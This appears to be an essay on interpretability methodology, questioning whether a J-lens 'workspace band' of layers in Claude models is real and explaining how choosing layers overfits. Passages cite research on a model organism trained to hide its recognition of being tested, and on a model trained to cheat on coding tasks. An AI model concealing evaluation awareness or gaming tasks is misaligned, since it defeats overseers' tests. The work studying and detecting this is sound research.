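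Compression is the weaker part of the account, because the entropy valley comes almost entirely from one token's massive activation. That activation also appears at a different depth from the band's onset in Claude. In Pythia-410M, it appears at layer 5 of 24, about 21% of the way through. Comparing the two depths in one model would be more informative. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues have already prevented the massive activation in Llama 3, so a researcher could fit a J-lens to the altered model and see whether the band's onset moves. If the band stays where it was, compression is not its cause.

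### Gradual refinement with no special layers

A middle band might also appear even if no layer is special. Each layer could improve the prediction slightly, with the band starting wherever the accumulated change becomes large enough for a statistic to detect. Work with the logit lens and the tuned lens found that predictions are refined gradually across depth, as Ostrow, Qian and colleagues recount in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026).

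Excess kurtosis shows how a steady change can look like an onset. Take the earlier example of 10,000 token scores drawn from a standard normal distribution, and raise ten of them by the same amount at every step:

| Score of the ten tokens | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess kurtosis | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 7.7 | 15 |

The ten tokens stood out more by an equal amount at every step, but on a graph the kurtosis seems to start rising around the third step because taking the fourth power hides the early growth and exaggerates the late growth. Several of the other lens measurements also stay near zero until some signal is strong enough to exceed the noise, so they could all start to move away from zero at a similar depth without any abrupt change in the model.

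The strictest version of this idea, in which every layer does the same job, is already hard to defend. Deleting the first layer makes performance collapse in many models, and in Llama 3.1 70B the influence of layers on later tokens drops near the middle. The layers' job may still change gradually with depth, without a sharp boundary. If so, researchers who measure every layer should find that the differences between neighboring layers are spread fairly evenly. If several measurements that don't use a lens all jumped within the same two or three layers, that would be strong evidence against gradual change.

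### What the J-lens is built to find

The band may also owe something to the lens. Ostrow and colleagues worked out which directions survive the averaging that defines the J-lens. Imagine a small push to an activation along some direction, and record the response in the final residual stream at later tokens and in many different texts. The strength of the averaged response is the product of three numbers:

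strength = a × ρ_τ × ρ_c

- Magnitude, a, is the average length of the response.
- Lag coherence, ρ_τ, measures how far the responses at different later tokens point the same way.
- Context coherence, ρ_c, measures how far the responses in different texts point the same way.

Each coherence is the length of the average of a set of vectors divided by their average length, so it lies between 0 and 1. If the responses at two later tokens are (1, 0) and (0, 1), their average is (0.5, 0.5), which has length 0.71. Each response has length 1, so the lag coherence is 0.71. Responses of (1, 0) and (−1, 0) would cancel, giving a lag coherence of 0.

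A direction with a magnitude of 10 and coherences of 0.5 and 0.2 has a strength of 1, while one with a magnitude of 2 and both coherences at 0.9 has a strength of 1.62. The lens ranks the second higher, even though a push along the first changes the final stream five times as much. *An exploration of the J-lens*, the informal analysis of Gemma-4-31B, likewise describes the lens's top directions as those with large, consistent effects across many examples.

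This preference explains some of Anthropic's results. When Claude concentrates on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence, that topic stays the same from token to token, so it has high lag coherence and appears in the readout. The theory also explains how the J-space can matter while accounting for so little variance, because none of the three numbers depends on how much activations normally vary along a direction.

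Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory on two-layer transformers trained to predict the next token in sequences generated from three hidden quantities, each moving around a ring of states. When the quantities differed only in how long they persisted, the lens ranked them by persistence in every training run. When they moved at different speeds, the lens put the steadiest first in every run at the first layer and in all but one at the second. Its ranking also followed context coherence, but those results were noisier.

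The lens gave the same kind of ranking for a Bayes filter, a formula that tracks the hidden quantities as well as possible from the tokens so far. A Bayes filter has no layers in which a band could form, and this one handled each hidden quantity separately. Finding a set of favored directions is therefore not by itself evidence of a workspace. It isn't evidence against one either, because a format that many circuits share should have consistent effects across contexts. Ostrow and colleagues take no position on whether the J-space is a workspace.

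Their theory doesn't explain the edges of the band, and a two-layer model has no middle in which to look for them. But the simplified model at the start of the paper suggests what the lens alone would produce. In that model, the response to a push grows or shrinks at a constant rate χ per layer, so its size with T layers to go is proportional to e^(Tχ). Suppose there are thousands of directions, and each has a rate 0.001 lower than the one before. The number of directions needed to capture 90% of the lens's total squared strength is then about 1,150/T:

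| Layers left before the output | 60 | 40 | 20 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions needed | 19 | 29 | 58 | 230 |

Early layers would depend on very few directions even if every layer of the model worked the same way. This matches the low effective dimension of the J-lens vectors before L38. But in such a model, the number of directions would rise smoothly and climb fastest near the output, whereas Gurnee and colleagues found a sharp rise near L38 and a smaller one near L92. Real growth rates can vary with depth, so the mismatch doesn't rule out the lens as the cause, but it does suggest that something about the network, and not only the averaging, probably changes near the onset.

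Ostrow and colleagues also propose a variant called the ω-J-lens, which gives later tokens weights that rotate at a chosen speed. This picks out responses that change at that speed and suppresses steady ones. It worked as intended in the small models. In a large model, it could be used to look for information that changes with every word, such as grammar. If fast-changing information had a separate band at other depths, L38 to L92 would be the band for slowly changing content, not for computation in general.

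A related objection is that training might produce a middle region in every autoregressive model (one that generates text a token at a time), whether or not that region works as a workspace. Any network that predicts the next token starts with the current token and ends with a prediction, so whatever resembles neither has to be somewhere in between. Anthropic did find workspace-like features in a base model, which had learned only to predict text. Dehaene and Naccache agree that training produces these features, and think it does so because they are useful for flexible planning.

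The objection explains why there should be a middle but predicts little about what happens there. For example, it doesn't explain why replacing the intermediate values in an arithmetic problem should work at successive depths, in the order of the calculation. A direct test would be to train a model on artificial text that requires no reasoning, because each token depends only on the few before it. If the J-lens found the same band in that model, the band would not be evidence of reasoning.

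### What a fixed neuron basis means for the edges

Two posts by Shone and Dunlap from November 2026 are relevant to whether the layers inside and outside a band use different formats. Both are about the fixed direction along which each MLP neuron writes. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the network. In *Part 2*, they treated each neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on, and reported that these vectors steer a model about as well as trained methods do.

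If a model used one direction for "France" before layer 38 and an unrelated direction after it, moving the output of a "France" neuron from layer 10 to layer 40 would make that output meaningless. The finding is therefore evidence against edges where the format changes abruptly. A stable format is also useful because what layer 10 writes stays in the stream, and layer 40 has to read it alongside what the layers in between have written.

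The band could have a sharp edge even if the format stays the same across layers. Layers 10 and 40 could use the same direction for "France", while only layers after the onset write such concepts often, or only those layers respond to them. The number of active concepts could then jump at L38 without any change in how the model represents each one.

The result makes the early layers more puzzling. Before L38, the J-lens vectors were nearly at right angles to those of the logit lens, which is hard to reconcile with a format that stays the same throughout. The earliest layers may be exceptions, since the result covers only "most layers", or averaging may have distorted the J-lens there. Shone and Dunlap also use the J-lens to interpret what neurons write, so their work is not entirely independent of it.

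Comparing moves of equal length would test whether the band's edges mark a change of format. In a 64-layer model whose band starts at layer 24, moving a neuron's output from layer 19 to layer 29 crosses an edge, while moving it from layer 30 to layer 40 does not. If the output keeps its meaning equally well in both moves, that edge does not mark a change of format.

### Predictions that could fail

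| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared workspace | Many circuits can use different kinds of content from about the same layer | Arithmetic, translation and planning each have their own onset |
| Abstraction phase | The onset moves earlier during training, along with the peak in intrinsic dimension | The peak moves and the onset stays |
| Mixing, compression, refinement | Middle layers need little attention between tokens, and the edges follow the massive activation | Blocking that attention ruins multi-step answers, or the band survives without the massive activation |
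| Gradual refinement | Changes are spread over many layers, with no clear edges | Several measurements made without a lens jump within the same two or three layers |
| Lens or next-token training | The band moves when the averaging changes, or appears in models with nothing to reason about | Patches built without the lens find the same edges, and those models have no band |

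## How choosing the band overfits

To test any of these explanations, a researcher has to decide which layers belong to the band, and usually does so by looking at results. Layers stand out on one set of prompts partly by luck, so choosing the ones that stand out most also selects for luck. The band then overfits, meaning it fits the data used to choose it better than it will fit new prompts, another task or another model.

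### The best of 32 equal layers

Suppose a model has 32 layers, and an intervention at any one of them changes the answer to exactly half of all questions of a certain type. A researcher who doesn't know this tests the intervention at each layer on 100 of these questions. Each measured rate has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points, so about two-thirds of the rates will fall between 45% and 55%.

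On average, the highest of 32 independent scores lies 2.07 standard errors above the true value. The best layer will therefore score about 60%, which is 10 points too high. The usual 95% confidence interval around that score runs from about 51% to 70% and excludes the true rate. A layer picked in advance would have a 2.8% chance of scoring 60% or more, but the chance that at least one of the 32 layers does so is about three in five. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) explains that a confidence interval's guarantee applies to a single quantity fixed in advance, and that the intervals become too optimistic when a researcher scans many components and picks the best.

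Real layers are not independent. Layers 20 and 21 share most of the residual stream, and researchers normally test both on the same questions, so a lucky set of questions raises both scores. If the 32 layers behave like about 8 independent choices, the expected excess falls to 1.42 standard errors, or about 7 points.

The same correlation makes noise look like a band. Luck that raises layer 20 tends to raise its neighbors too, so the profile shows a smooth hump instead of a lone spike. *Hidden APIs in Language Models* (2026) found high values from about layer 16 to layer 23 of a Qwen model and points out that its result doesn't depend on one isolated layer. That width is mildly reassuring. The curve also peaked in the same region after averaging over several random seeds, which is more convincing because luck from a single run would tend to cancel out.

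Picking the layer with the highest score can select the wrong layer as well as inflate the score. Suppose layer 14 has a true rate of 55% and the other 31 layers have a true rate of 50%. With 100 questions per layer and independent scores, layer 14 scores highest only about 17% of the time. With 1,600 questions per layer, the standard error of each score falls to 1.25 points, and layer 14 scores highest about 96% of the time.

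If layer 20 scores highest by luck, testing it again on new questions will correct its inflated score but won't reveal that layer 14 is better. For someone who only needs a layer for steering, using layer 20 loses five points, but a report that the computation is concentrated there would be wrong.

*Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), a study of how a language model represents demographic identity, shows this overfitting in practice. It compared each of 32 layers with a control that used random layers. The effects were tiny, between 0.001 and 0.012. According to the paper, reporting the average effects without correcting for the choice of layer and for clusters of related data would have produced three wrong locations.

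The same study shows that a layer can be a fair choice for one test and a biased one for another. The researchers first noticed layer 1 in a sweep that included prompts combining race and religion, so they warn that its p-value of 0.016 on those prompts is subject to selection bias. They added three other types of prompt after layer 1 was already a candidate, so those results don't have this problem.

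### Counting the bands

A band has two edges, so there are many more bands than layers. A model with L layers has L bands of one layer, L − 1 bands of two adjacent layers, and so on down to one band of all L layers, for a total of L(L + 1)/2. The 25 depths that Gurnee and colleagues measured allow 325 bands. Ng's search for a block worth repeating in a 64-layer model had 2,080 candidates.

Other choices multiply this number. Suppose a researcher has 325 possible bands, six statistics, three thresholds for counting a concept as present, four token positions and five intervention strengths. That makes 325 × 6 × 3 × 4 × 5 = 117,000 possible analyses. If they were all independent and equally good, and the researcher scored each on 100 questions as before, the best result would exceed the truth by about 22 points:

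| Independent options | 8 | 32 | 2,080 | 117,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected excess in standard errors | 1.4 | 2.1 | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| Expected excess in percentage points | 7 | 10 | 17 | 22 |

The excess grows slowly, and the real figure would be lower than those in the last two columns because most of the candidate bands overlap. For example, a band from layer 14 to layer 40 shares 25 of its 27 layers with a band from layer 15 to layer 39.

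The alternative analyses matter even if nobody runs all 117,000 of them. A researcher who sees a hump in a profile and tests only that hump has run one test, but would have run a different one if the hump had been elsewhere. Readers who see only the final analysis can't tell how many others the researcher might have run if the data had looked different.

Reasonable analysis choices can change the conclusion even when nobody is searching for a good result. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts how brain-imaging research groups reached different results when they analyzed the same dataset to answer the same question. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) similarly claims that, in interpretability, evidence for circuits does not survive reasonable changes to the analysis.

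*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* makes many such choices of layer and band. It uses readouts from L58 in an example about a painkiller overdose, L75 in one about Claude's preferences, L79 in one about word lists and L71 in a test of an automated auditor. Some of its averages cover L38 to L92, while others cover L38 to L79, L38 to L83 or L67 to L92. Several of the single-layer readouts are only illustrations, and L71 has a clear justification because an earlier study used the same layer. Gurnee and colleagues also checked that the main findings on word lists didn't depend on how high a word had to rank to count as present. In a study of a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, they reported results for three token positions, including those where the signal was weaker. Reporting the other averages over L38 to L92 as well would show whether the narrower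 ranges affected the results.

The edges of the original band might be elsewhere with another lens, another kind of text or another edge rule. This is a larger risk than random noise. A model gives the same activations whenever it reads the same text, so the noise in a layer profile comes mainly from which texts the researcher uses. Gurnee and colleagues fitted the J-lens to about 128,000 tokens and measured its kurtosis on a large dataset, so chance alone is unlikely to have produced the rise near L38.

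Freedom to choose layers can also bias a comparison if one side has more of it. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) compared three trained vision models with four untrained baselines, using images generated from known factors. When the analysis used the best layer for each condition, a baseline rivaled a trained model in only one of the 12 pairings. When it used the same relative depth for every model, a baseline rivaled a trained model in five pairings, and raw pixels outperformed all three trained models.

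Raw pixels have no layers to choose from, so picking the best layer can only help the trained models. Using a fixed depth instead can put a trained model at an unfair disadvantage if that depth suits it badly. The choice doesn't always matter. In the paper's speech experiments, no baseline rivaled a trained model with either method.

### Circular analysis in brain imaging

Neuroscientists had already had this problem with brain scans, which divide the brain into tens of thousands of small volumes called voxels. A researcher might look for voxels that respond to faces and then report how strongly they respond, using the same scans for both steps. In 2009, Kriegeskorte and colleagues called this circular analysis, or double dipping. Selecting voxels is normal, but measuring them with the same data that selected them is an error, because the noise that helped a voxel pass the selection also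 inflates its measured response.

Vul and colleagues made a related criticism in the same year. Many studies had reported very high correlations between people's brain activity and their emotions or personality traits. Imperfect measurements limit how high such correlations should be. If a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8 and a brain measurement 0.7, even a perfect underlying link should give a correlation of only about √(0.8 × 0.7), or 0.75. Vul and colleagues argued that many of the higher values arose because researchers picked voxels whose correlations passed a threshold, then reported the correlations of those same voxels.

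Small samples make the inflation worse. With 16 participants, a voxel needs a correlation of at least 0.74 to reach p < 0.001, so every voxel that passes will seem strongly linked to the trait, even if the true correlation is 0.3.

Lieberman and colleagues replied that searching the whole brain with a suitably strict threshold is a valid way to establish that a link exists, and that the inflation was smaller than Vul and colleagues had implied. Yarkoni attributed more of it to small samples. These positions are largely compatible. A strict threshold protects against false links, but it doesn't make the reported correlation accurate. Similarly, a corrected test across 64 layers can establish that some layer matters while exaggerating how much.

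Some of the evidence for the workspace band is circular in this sense. Gurnee and colleagues set the band's edges where J-lens readouts became meaningful and where they turned into next-token predictions, so finding meaningful readouts inside the band is partly a result of how they chose it. The success of concept swaps inside the band isn't circular, because they didn't use the swaps to set the edges.

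The best-known warning about searching too many voxels is a brain scan of a dead salmon. Researchers showed the fish photographs of people in social situations and, in the words of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, "ostensibly asked it to judge their emotions". A standard analysis found voxels that seemed to predict the emotional content, because it didn't correct for the number of voxels tested.

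*The Dead Salmons* repeats the exercise with a BERT model that has random weights and so has learned nothing about language. It runs the model on 300 sentences from film reviews, averages the activations in each sentence, and splits each layer's averages into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Several combinations of layer and component correlated with whether a review was positive, at p < 0.05. This is unsurprising, because in a grid of 240 combinations about 12 will pass that threshold by chance.

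The paper notes that an ordinary correction for multiple comparisons should remove these correlations. Its other result is harder to dismiss, because a simple probe trained on the random model's activations predicted sentiment better than chance on sentences it had not seen. This is probably because a random network still gives different words different vectors, and words like "awful" are good clues to sentiment. The probe's accuracy would therefore hold up on new reviews even though no layer of the model had computed sentiment. Testing on new data corrects for luck, but being able to read something from a layer still doesn't show that the model computes it there.

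*The Dead Salmons* emphasizes that redundancy can leave the location undetermined even in a causal test. If layers 14 to 20 and layers 34 to 40 can each produce an answer alone, a search for the single best band could select either, and more data of the same kind would not justify preferring one.

### Ablating only L38 to L54

Gurnee and colleagues used a narrower range of layers when they asked Claude models to narrate their stream of consciousness. They applied their usual ablation of the ten strongest J-lens directions, but only from L38 to L54, the first third of the workspace band, because removing more directions or using later layers tended to make the responses incoherent.

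The models still wrote fluently about their own processing, but in a more detached and mechanical way. To measure the change, Gurnee and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 make three yes-or-no judgments about the experiential language in each response. The average score fell sharply in Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The results exclude Haiku 4.5 because it became incoherent before the character of its responses changed.

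Avoiding incoherence is a sensible reason to narrow the range, and the paper states it openly. This choice is also less circular than picking the range with the largest drop in experiential language, because coherence isn't the outcome the experiment measures. But coherence and the outcome aren't entirely separate, since a setting was useful only if the text changed in tone while staying coherent. Leaving out Haiku 4.5 adds to the problem, because the finding applies only to models that have such a setting, and one of the four models tried did not have one.

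Control runs changed the activations by the same amount, at the same layers and token positions, but along other directions, and the score stayed near its normal level. This is good evidence that a disturbance of this size between L38 and L54 isn't enough by itself to make the model sound mechanical. A test with short stories supports this conclusion, because removing the J-lens directions reduced the stories' experiential language but lowered their quality only slightly.

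Gurnee and colleagues found further support with a different intervention. They switched off the broadcast heads, which make up 1% of the attention heads in the workspace layers, and this reproduced roughly a third of the drop in experiential language. Switching off random heads in the same layers had almost no effect. They still used the J-lens to choose which heads to switch off, but the result did not depend on the choice of L38 to L54.

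None of these controls shows that experiential language depends most on the J-space at L38 to L54. The matched controls only compare directions within the same layers. Removing J-lens directions at later layers tends to damage the text, so the experiment can't easily show whether those layers matter less or more. The result also can't be assumed to apply to the whole band, since ablating early and late parts of it had opposite effects when the model had to avoid naming a country.

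The controls were also tested at a range chosen to suit the J-space ablation. Suppose the ablation and the control have the same true effect at each of eight equally good ranges, and a researcher picks the range where the ablation looks strongest. The ablation's measured effect will then be 1.42 standard errors too high on average. The control's effect will not be inflated if its noise is independent, so the ablation will tend to look stronger than the control even though it isn't. A fairer comparison would also test each control at the range where its own effect is largest.

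The drop in this case was probably too large to come from a lucky choice of range. Luck is a more plausible explanation for smaller effects, such as the one Gurnee and colleagues found when they asked models direct questions about their experience.

### Tuning the strength for each prompt

Researchers can also overfit the strength of an intervention, even if they keep the layers fixed. In a preliminary study of Qwen 3.6 27B, included in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda, Blank and Bhatia noticed four Chinese tokens in the J-lens readout for ambiguous text, such as a line of poetry that at first looks like prose. The tokens have meanings such as "what does it mean" and "this sentence". The researchers call them interpretative meta-tokens and suspect that these tokens help the model identify the kind of text it is processing.

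To test this, they steered the model away from the meta-tokens by subtracting their J-lens vectors. In one prompt, a user remarked that a boiled egg every morning is hard to beat. The model normally recognized the pun, but in the example they give, the steered model praised the nutritional value of eggs. Steering against the meta-tokens reduced recognition of puns, rhymes and wordplay more than the comparison steering did.

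Nanda, Blank and Bhatia searched separately for every prompt and vector, increasing the strength until they found the largest value at which the model stayed coherent. This is well justified because prompts and vectors differ in how much steering the model can tolerate, so one fixed strength might have no effect in one case and ruin the text in another. They chose each strength based on coherence, not the size of the drop.

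But the procedure makes the vectors harder to compare. If the model tolerates twice as much steering along the meta-tokens as along another vector, the procedure will steer twice as strongly along the meta-tokens. The larger effect could then come from the strength rather than the meaning. Showing each vector's effect at every strength, or comparing the vectors at equal strengths, would help separate these explanations.

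Filtering the responses can also distort the recognition rate, which is the share of coherent, on-topic responses in which the model recognized the context. Suppose the model recognizes a pun in 40 of 50 normal responses, or 80%. Steering then makes 20 of those 40 incoherent and leaves the other 30 responses unchanged. Among the coherent responses, the rate falls to 20 of 30, or 67%. Recognition seems to drop by 13 points even though no coherent response has changed from recognizing the pun to missing it.

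The study also used only two prompts in each of three categories, with 50 responses per prompt. More responses give a more precise estimate for each prompt, but they don't show what would happen with other prompts. Nanda, Blank and Bhatia selected the prompts by hand because the meta-tokens were prominent in them, not because steering worked on them. They describe the results as preliminary and say it is hard to rule out that steering simply breaks the model.

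They also report that steering at a single token position had no effect and that removing the meta-token directions, instead of steering against them, was largely ineffective. Reporting these failures lets readers see some of the alternatives that were tried. The choice of layers seems to have mattered little, because steering throughout the workspace layers worked about as well as steering only where the meta-tokens were prominent. The experiment therefore provides some evidence that the meta-tokens affect the output, but little about where the band begins or ends.

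### A band from one task or one model

Testing a band on new prompts, however many, won't reveal overfitting if they are all of the same type as the old ones. Suppose a model does arithmetic mainly between 60% and 80% of its depth and translates mainly between 30% and 50%. A researcher who studies only arithmetic will find the same band with every new set of arithmetic prompts. The band is right for arithmetic, but the researcher would be wrong to call it the place where the model reasons.

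Averaging over both tasks could merge the two ranges into one band from 30% to 80%, even though neither task mainly uses the layers between 50% and 60%. Plotting each task separately would show the gap.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) shows that the best layer for steering can differ between families of model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have an unusual behavior so that they can test whether interpretability methods detect it. In the ItalianFood family, steering worked considerably better at the middle layer than at later ones. In the MilitarySubmarine family, later layers worked better. A researcher who studied only ItalianFood could choose the middle layer on one set of prompts, confirm it on another and still recommend the wrong layer for MilitarySubmarine.

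The best layer also depended on the method. The logit lens usually did much better at later layers of these models than at the middle layer, where earlier work had focused. In the 16-layer OLMo, the logit lens's results at layer 7 were no better than the disagreement between judges in almost every condition. Activation oracles, models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, worked well at both layer 7 and layer 14. Their results at the two layers often differed widely, but neither layer was consistently better.

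*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes a broader form of this error. Researchers tend to assume that a phenomenon is organized at the level where their method gave promising results, such as single neurons or circuits, without considering other levels. Its counterexample is a study of the prefrontal cortex in which information about a task could still be read from a group of neurons after the researchers excluded those that individually responded to the task. A band of layers is also a level of description. A method that compares layers will produce findings about layers, even if the real division is between types of token or between attention heads in the same layer.

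Gurnee and colleagues drew the L38 to L92 band mainly from statistics for Sonnet 4.5 and confirmed key results in two other Claude models. Agreement among these three is weaker evidence for a general rule than agreement among three unrelated models would be. The experiments inside the band cover many tasks, including arithmetic, rhyme and factual recall, but most use the band as a fixed range instead of estimating its edges for each task. They can show that something in the range matters for both rhyme and arithmetic, even if the two tasks depend on different layers within it.

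## How to check a band on data that did not choose it

A band that reflects how the model works should still stand out on prompts that played no part in choosing it. Checking this takes planning, because a set of prompts stops being independent once a researcher uses it to adjust an edge of the band, a threshold or the strength of an intervention.

### From the claim to the test

The steps below are in order, and each one removes an opportunity to fit the band to the results.

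1. Write down the claim, the statistic and the result that would count against the claim. "The middle layers matter" fits almost any outcome. "Swapping a concept in this band changes more answers than the same swap in any other run of equal length" can turn out to be false.
2. Split the prompts into three sets, one for choosing the band, one for tuning the intervention and one for the final test. Keep each family of related prompts together, so that the test set doesn't contain near copies of prompts from the other two.
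3. Choose the edges on the first set, if possible without task labels such as the correct answers. An unlabeled statistic, such as the kurtosis of a lens's scores, cannot favor layers just because an intervention happened to work there.
4. Tune the intervention on the second set, then freeze everything, including the edge rule and any reasons for excluding a prompt. Otherwise a disappointing test result can lead to small adjustments that each seem reasonable.
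5. Run the test once on the third set. A researcher who changes the band after seeing the result and tests it again has turned the third set into another tuning set.
6. Report the statistic at every layer, along with the uncertainty in the edges. Readers can then see whether the band has steep sides or is a slight rise that the edge rule had to cut somewhere.

A family is a group of prompts that share a template, a topic or a source. "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Japan is" belong to the same family. A random split would often put one in the set used to choose the band and the other in the test set, so the test would largely repeat the selection.

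Shared wording can mislead a researcher even when no two prompts are identical. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer when it recognizes a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the sign from earlier activations. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a random response with the sign scores higher than a random one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The prompts in BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and this difference alone predicts the sign with an AUC of 0.973. A layer that only encodes the first word would therefore appear to detect awareness of being tested, even on new BBH prompts. Testing on prompts from another source would reveal the mistake.

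*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) builds stricter splits into a common benchmark for methods that locate computation in language models. Each of its four tasks has a training set, a validation set for tuning, a public test set and a private test set. Researchers can't see the private set and must upload their results for scoring. One task uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", and its private set has names and objects that don't appear in the public training or test data. This rules out a method that works only for particular names. Testing on new sentence patterns would be even stricter.

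### Uncertain edges and small datasets

Bootstrapping estimates how much the band's edges depend on which prompts the researcher used. If the first set has ten prompt families, the researcher draws ten at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher recalculates the layer profile from this set, applies the same edge rule, and records the onset and the end. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the onsets gives an interval for the onset, and likewise for the end.

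Resampling whole families is better than resampling single prompts. Prompts in the same family tend to shift the profile in the same way, so resampling them individually would make the edges look more certain than they are. A histogram of the onsets is more informative than an interval. If the onset is at layer 24 in half of the repetitions and at layer 32 in the other half, the histogram shows both layers, while the average is layer 28, even though the onset was never there.

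A bootstrap measures only how much the result varies with the sample of prompts. It doesn't detect errors from the lens or the edge rule, because those are the same in every repetition. It also doesn't show that a band exists, since a rule that always returns three groups of layers will return a middle group in all 1,000 repetitions.

Three separate sets also require plenty of data. With only ten families, each set would have three or four, too few to represent a task. Nested cross-validation uses the same families for different purposes at different times:

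1. Set aside two of the ten families.
2. Divide the other eight into four pairs. For each candidate band and intervention strength, tune on three pairs, score on the fourth, and rotate until every pair has had its turn. Pick the candidate with the best average.
3. Test that candidate on the two families set aside.
4. Repeat with a different two set aside, until all ten families have served as test data once.

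The average of the five test scores is the result to report. Ordinary cross-validation ends after the second step, and its result is the best average, which is too favorable because of selection bias.

The five rounds may produce five different bands, so the reported average describes the procedure for choosing a band, not any one band. If the bands are similar, such as layers 22 to 57 and 24 to 58, the location is fairly stable. If one round gives layers 10 to 30 and another gives layers 40 to 60, the procedure may still predict well on new families, but the results don't support a claim about where the computation happens.

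### What the controls rule out

A band can pass a test on new prompts for reasons unrelated to its location. Each of these controls addresses a different one:

| Control | Alternative explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Bands of equal width elsewhere in the model | Changing that many layers has the same effect anywhere |
| Random directions of matched size | Any disturbance of that size changes the answer |
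| The same measurement on a network with random weights | The architecture or the wording of the prompts produces the profile without any learning |
| Shuffled labels | The search finds a band even when there is nothing to find |
| A second model family | The band comes from one developer's design or training |

Matched size means that the random change has the same length as the real one, at the same layers and token positions.

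A network with random weights can't answer questions, so this control suits profiles and probes better than interventions. It would be especially useful for the J-lens, which should show some late region even in a random network. Comparing the random and trained profiles would show how much of the trained model's change near L92 comes from the method.

The control matters more when the method is flexible. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) describe a public contest that used MIB, in which one team trained a small neural network to locate variables such as the position of the right answer. The team beat the standard linear method on several tasks, but Arad and colleagues warn that such a network is expressive enough to find variables that the model doesn't have. If the network also succeeded on a model with random weights, its success on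 the trained model would be weak evidence of what that model computes.

A researcher can shuffle the labels at random among the prompts and repeat the whole search, including the choice of the band's edges. Shuffling only at the final test would leave out that choice, which is the step most likely to overfit. If 20 of 1,000 shuffles give a result at least as good as the real one, the search would find a result that good by chance about 2% of the time.

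With a second model family, the researcher can keep the band's percentages of depth to test whether the location carries over, or apply the edge rule afresh to test whether the method does. One family is not enough for a general claim, since in the preregistered study of small models, swaps changed some answers in every Qwen3 model and none in GPT-2.

A control also needs to be chosen from as many variants as the method it is compared with. Donnelly and colleagues tested an activation oracle in 18 variants, and the best had a median AUC of 0.632 across four sets of prompts. The best of the 18 variants without the oracle's training scored 0.580, a difference of 0.052. Comparing the oracle's best variant with the same variant untrained, which scored 0.362, gives a difference of 0.270 and exaggerates the value of the training.

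### An invented example

Suppose a researcher wants to know which layers of a 64-layer model represent the intermediate concept in two-step questions. (All the results in this example are made up.) She has 600 prompts in 30 families of 20, and puts ten families (200 prompts) in each set.

On the first set, she measures the kurtosis of the lens's scores at every layer. Her edge rule gives a band from layer 24 to layer 58, which is 35 layers. Bootstrapping puts the onset between layers 22 and 27 and the end between layers 55 and 60. On the second set, she finds a direction for each concept at every layer by averaging activations, so that a lens that reads early layers poorly can't decide the outcome. She also picks the strength of the swap. Then she freezes everything and runs the test on the third set:

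| Layers changed | Direction | Answers that change to match |
|---|---|---|
| 24 to 58 (the band) | Intermediate concept | 60% |
| 23 to 57 | Intermediate concept | 59% |
| 30 to 64 | Intermediate concept | 52% |
| 1 to 35 | Intermediate concept | 31% |
| 24 to 58 | Random, same size | 3% |

A 35-layer band can start at any layer from 1 to 30. She tests all 30 positions, and her band ranks first. If every position were equally likely to rank first by luck, the chance of this would be 1 in 30, or 3.3%. That is below 5%, but it is a valid p-value only if the equal-chance assumption holds.

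The rank of 1 in 30 describes the result fairly, but it isn't a clean significance test because the positions overlap too much. All 30 include layers 30 to 35, and even the one that starts at layer 1 shares 12 layers with her band. If layer 40 alone were responsible for the effect, the 25 positions that include it would do about equally well, and tiny differences would decide which came first. The rank also can't go below 1 in 30, however strong the effect is.

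The random directions in the table show that a disturbance of the same size is not enough to change the answer to the matching one. The drop to 31% for layers 1 to 35 suggests that the later part of the band matters. But moving the band by one layer lowers the result by only one percentage point, so the test doesn't support layer 24 over layer 23 as the onset.

Shorter runs of layers would locate the effect more precisely. Seven non-overlapping blocks of five layers fit inside her band, and five such blocks fit outside it. But a swap over only five layers may fail because later layers write the original concept back.

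The 60% is also less precise than it looks. If all 200 prompts were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from 53% to 67%. But if results within a family have a correlation of 0.2, then with 20 prompts per family the variance is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8 times as large, and the interval widens to between 45% and 75%. Using 200 prompts from 20 families of ten would narrow it to between 49% and 71%, so adding new families usually helps more than adding prompts to existing ones.

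### What recent studies fixed and what they left open

The simplest way to keep test data from influencing a band is to use a band from someone else's work. Donnelly and colleagues did this for the J-lens. Of the 63 layers for which they had lenses, they averaged the readouts over layers 24 to 58, which corresponds to the range L38 to L92 that Gurnee and colleagues had published for Claude. They chose these layers without using their own labels, so the band can't have overfitted to those labels.

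But they still had to choose a readout and a position in the text. They compared 22 readouts, which differed in which words they scored and how they combined the scores, at 11 positions, for a total of 242 combinations. The best combination compared words such as "test" and "evaluation" with words such as "user" and "deployment" just before the model began its reasoning. Its median AUC was 0.717 across the four sets of prompts, but it was near chance on one of them. At the same position, a readout based on Anthropic's earlier work scored 0.531. They used the same labels to identify the best combination and to score it, so 0.717 is probably too high. Choosing the readout and position on two sets of prompts and scoring them on the other two would give a fairer figure.

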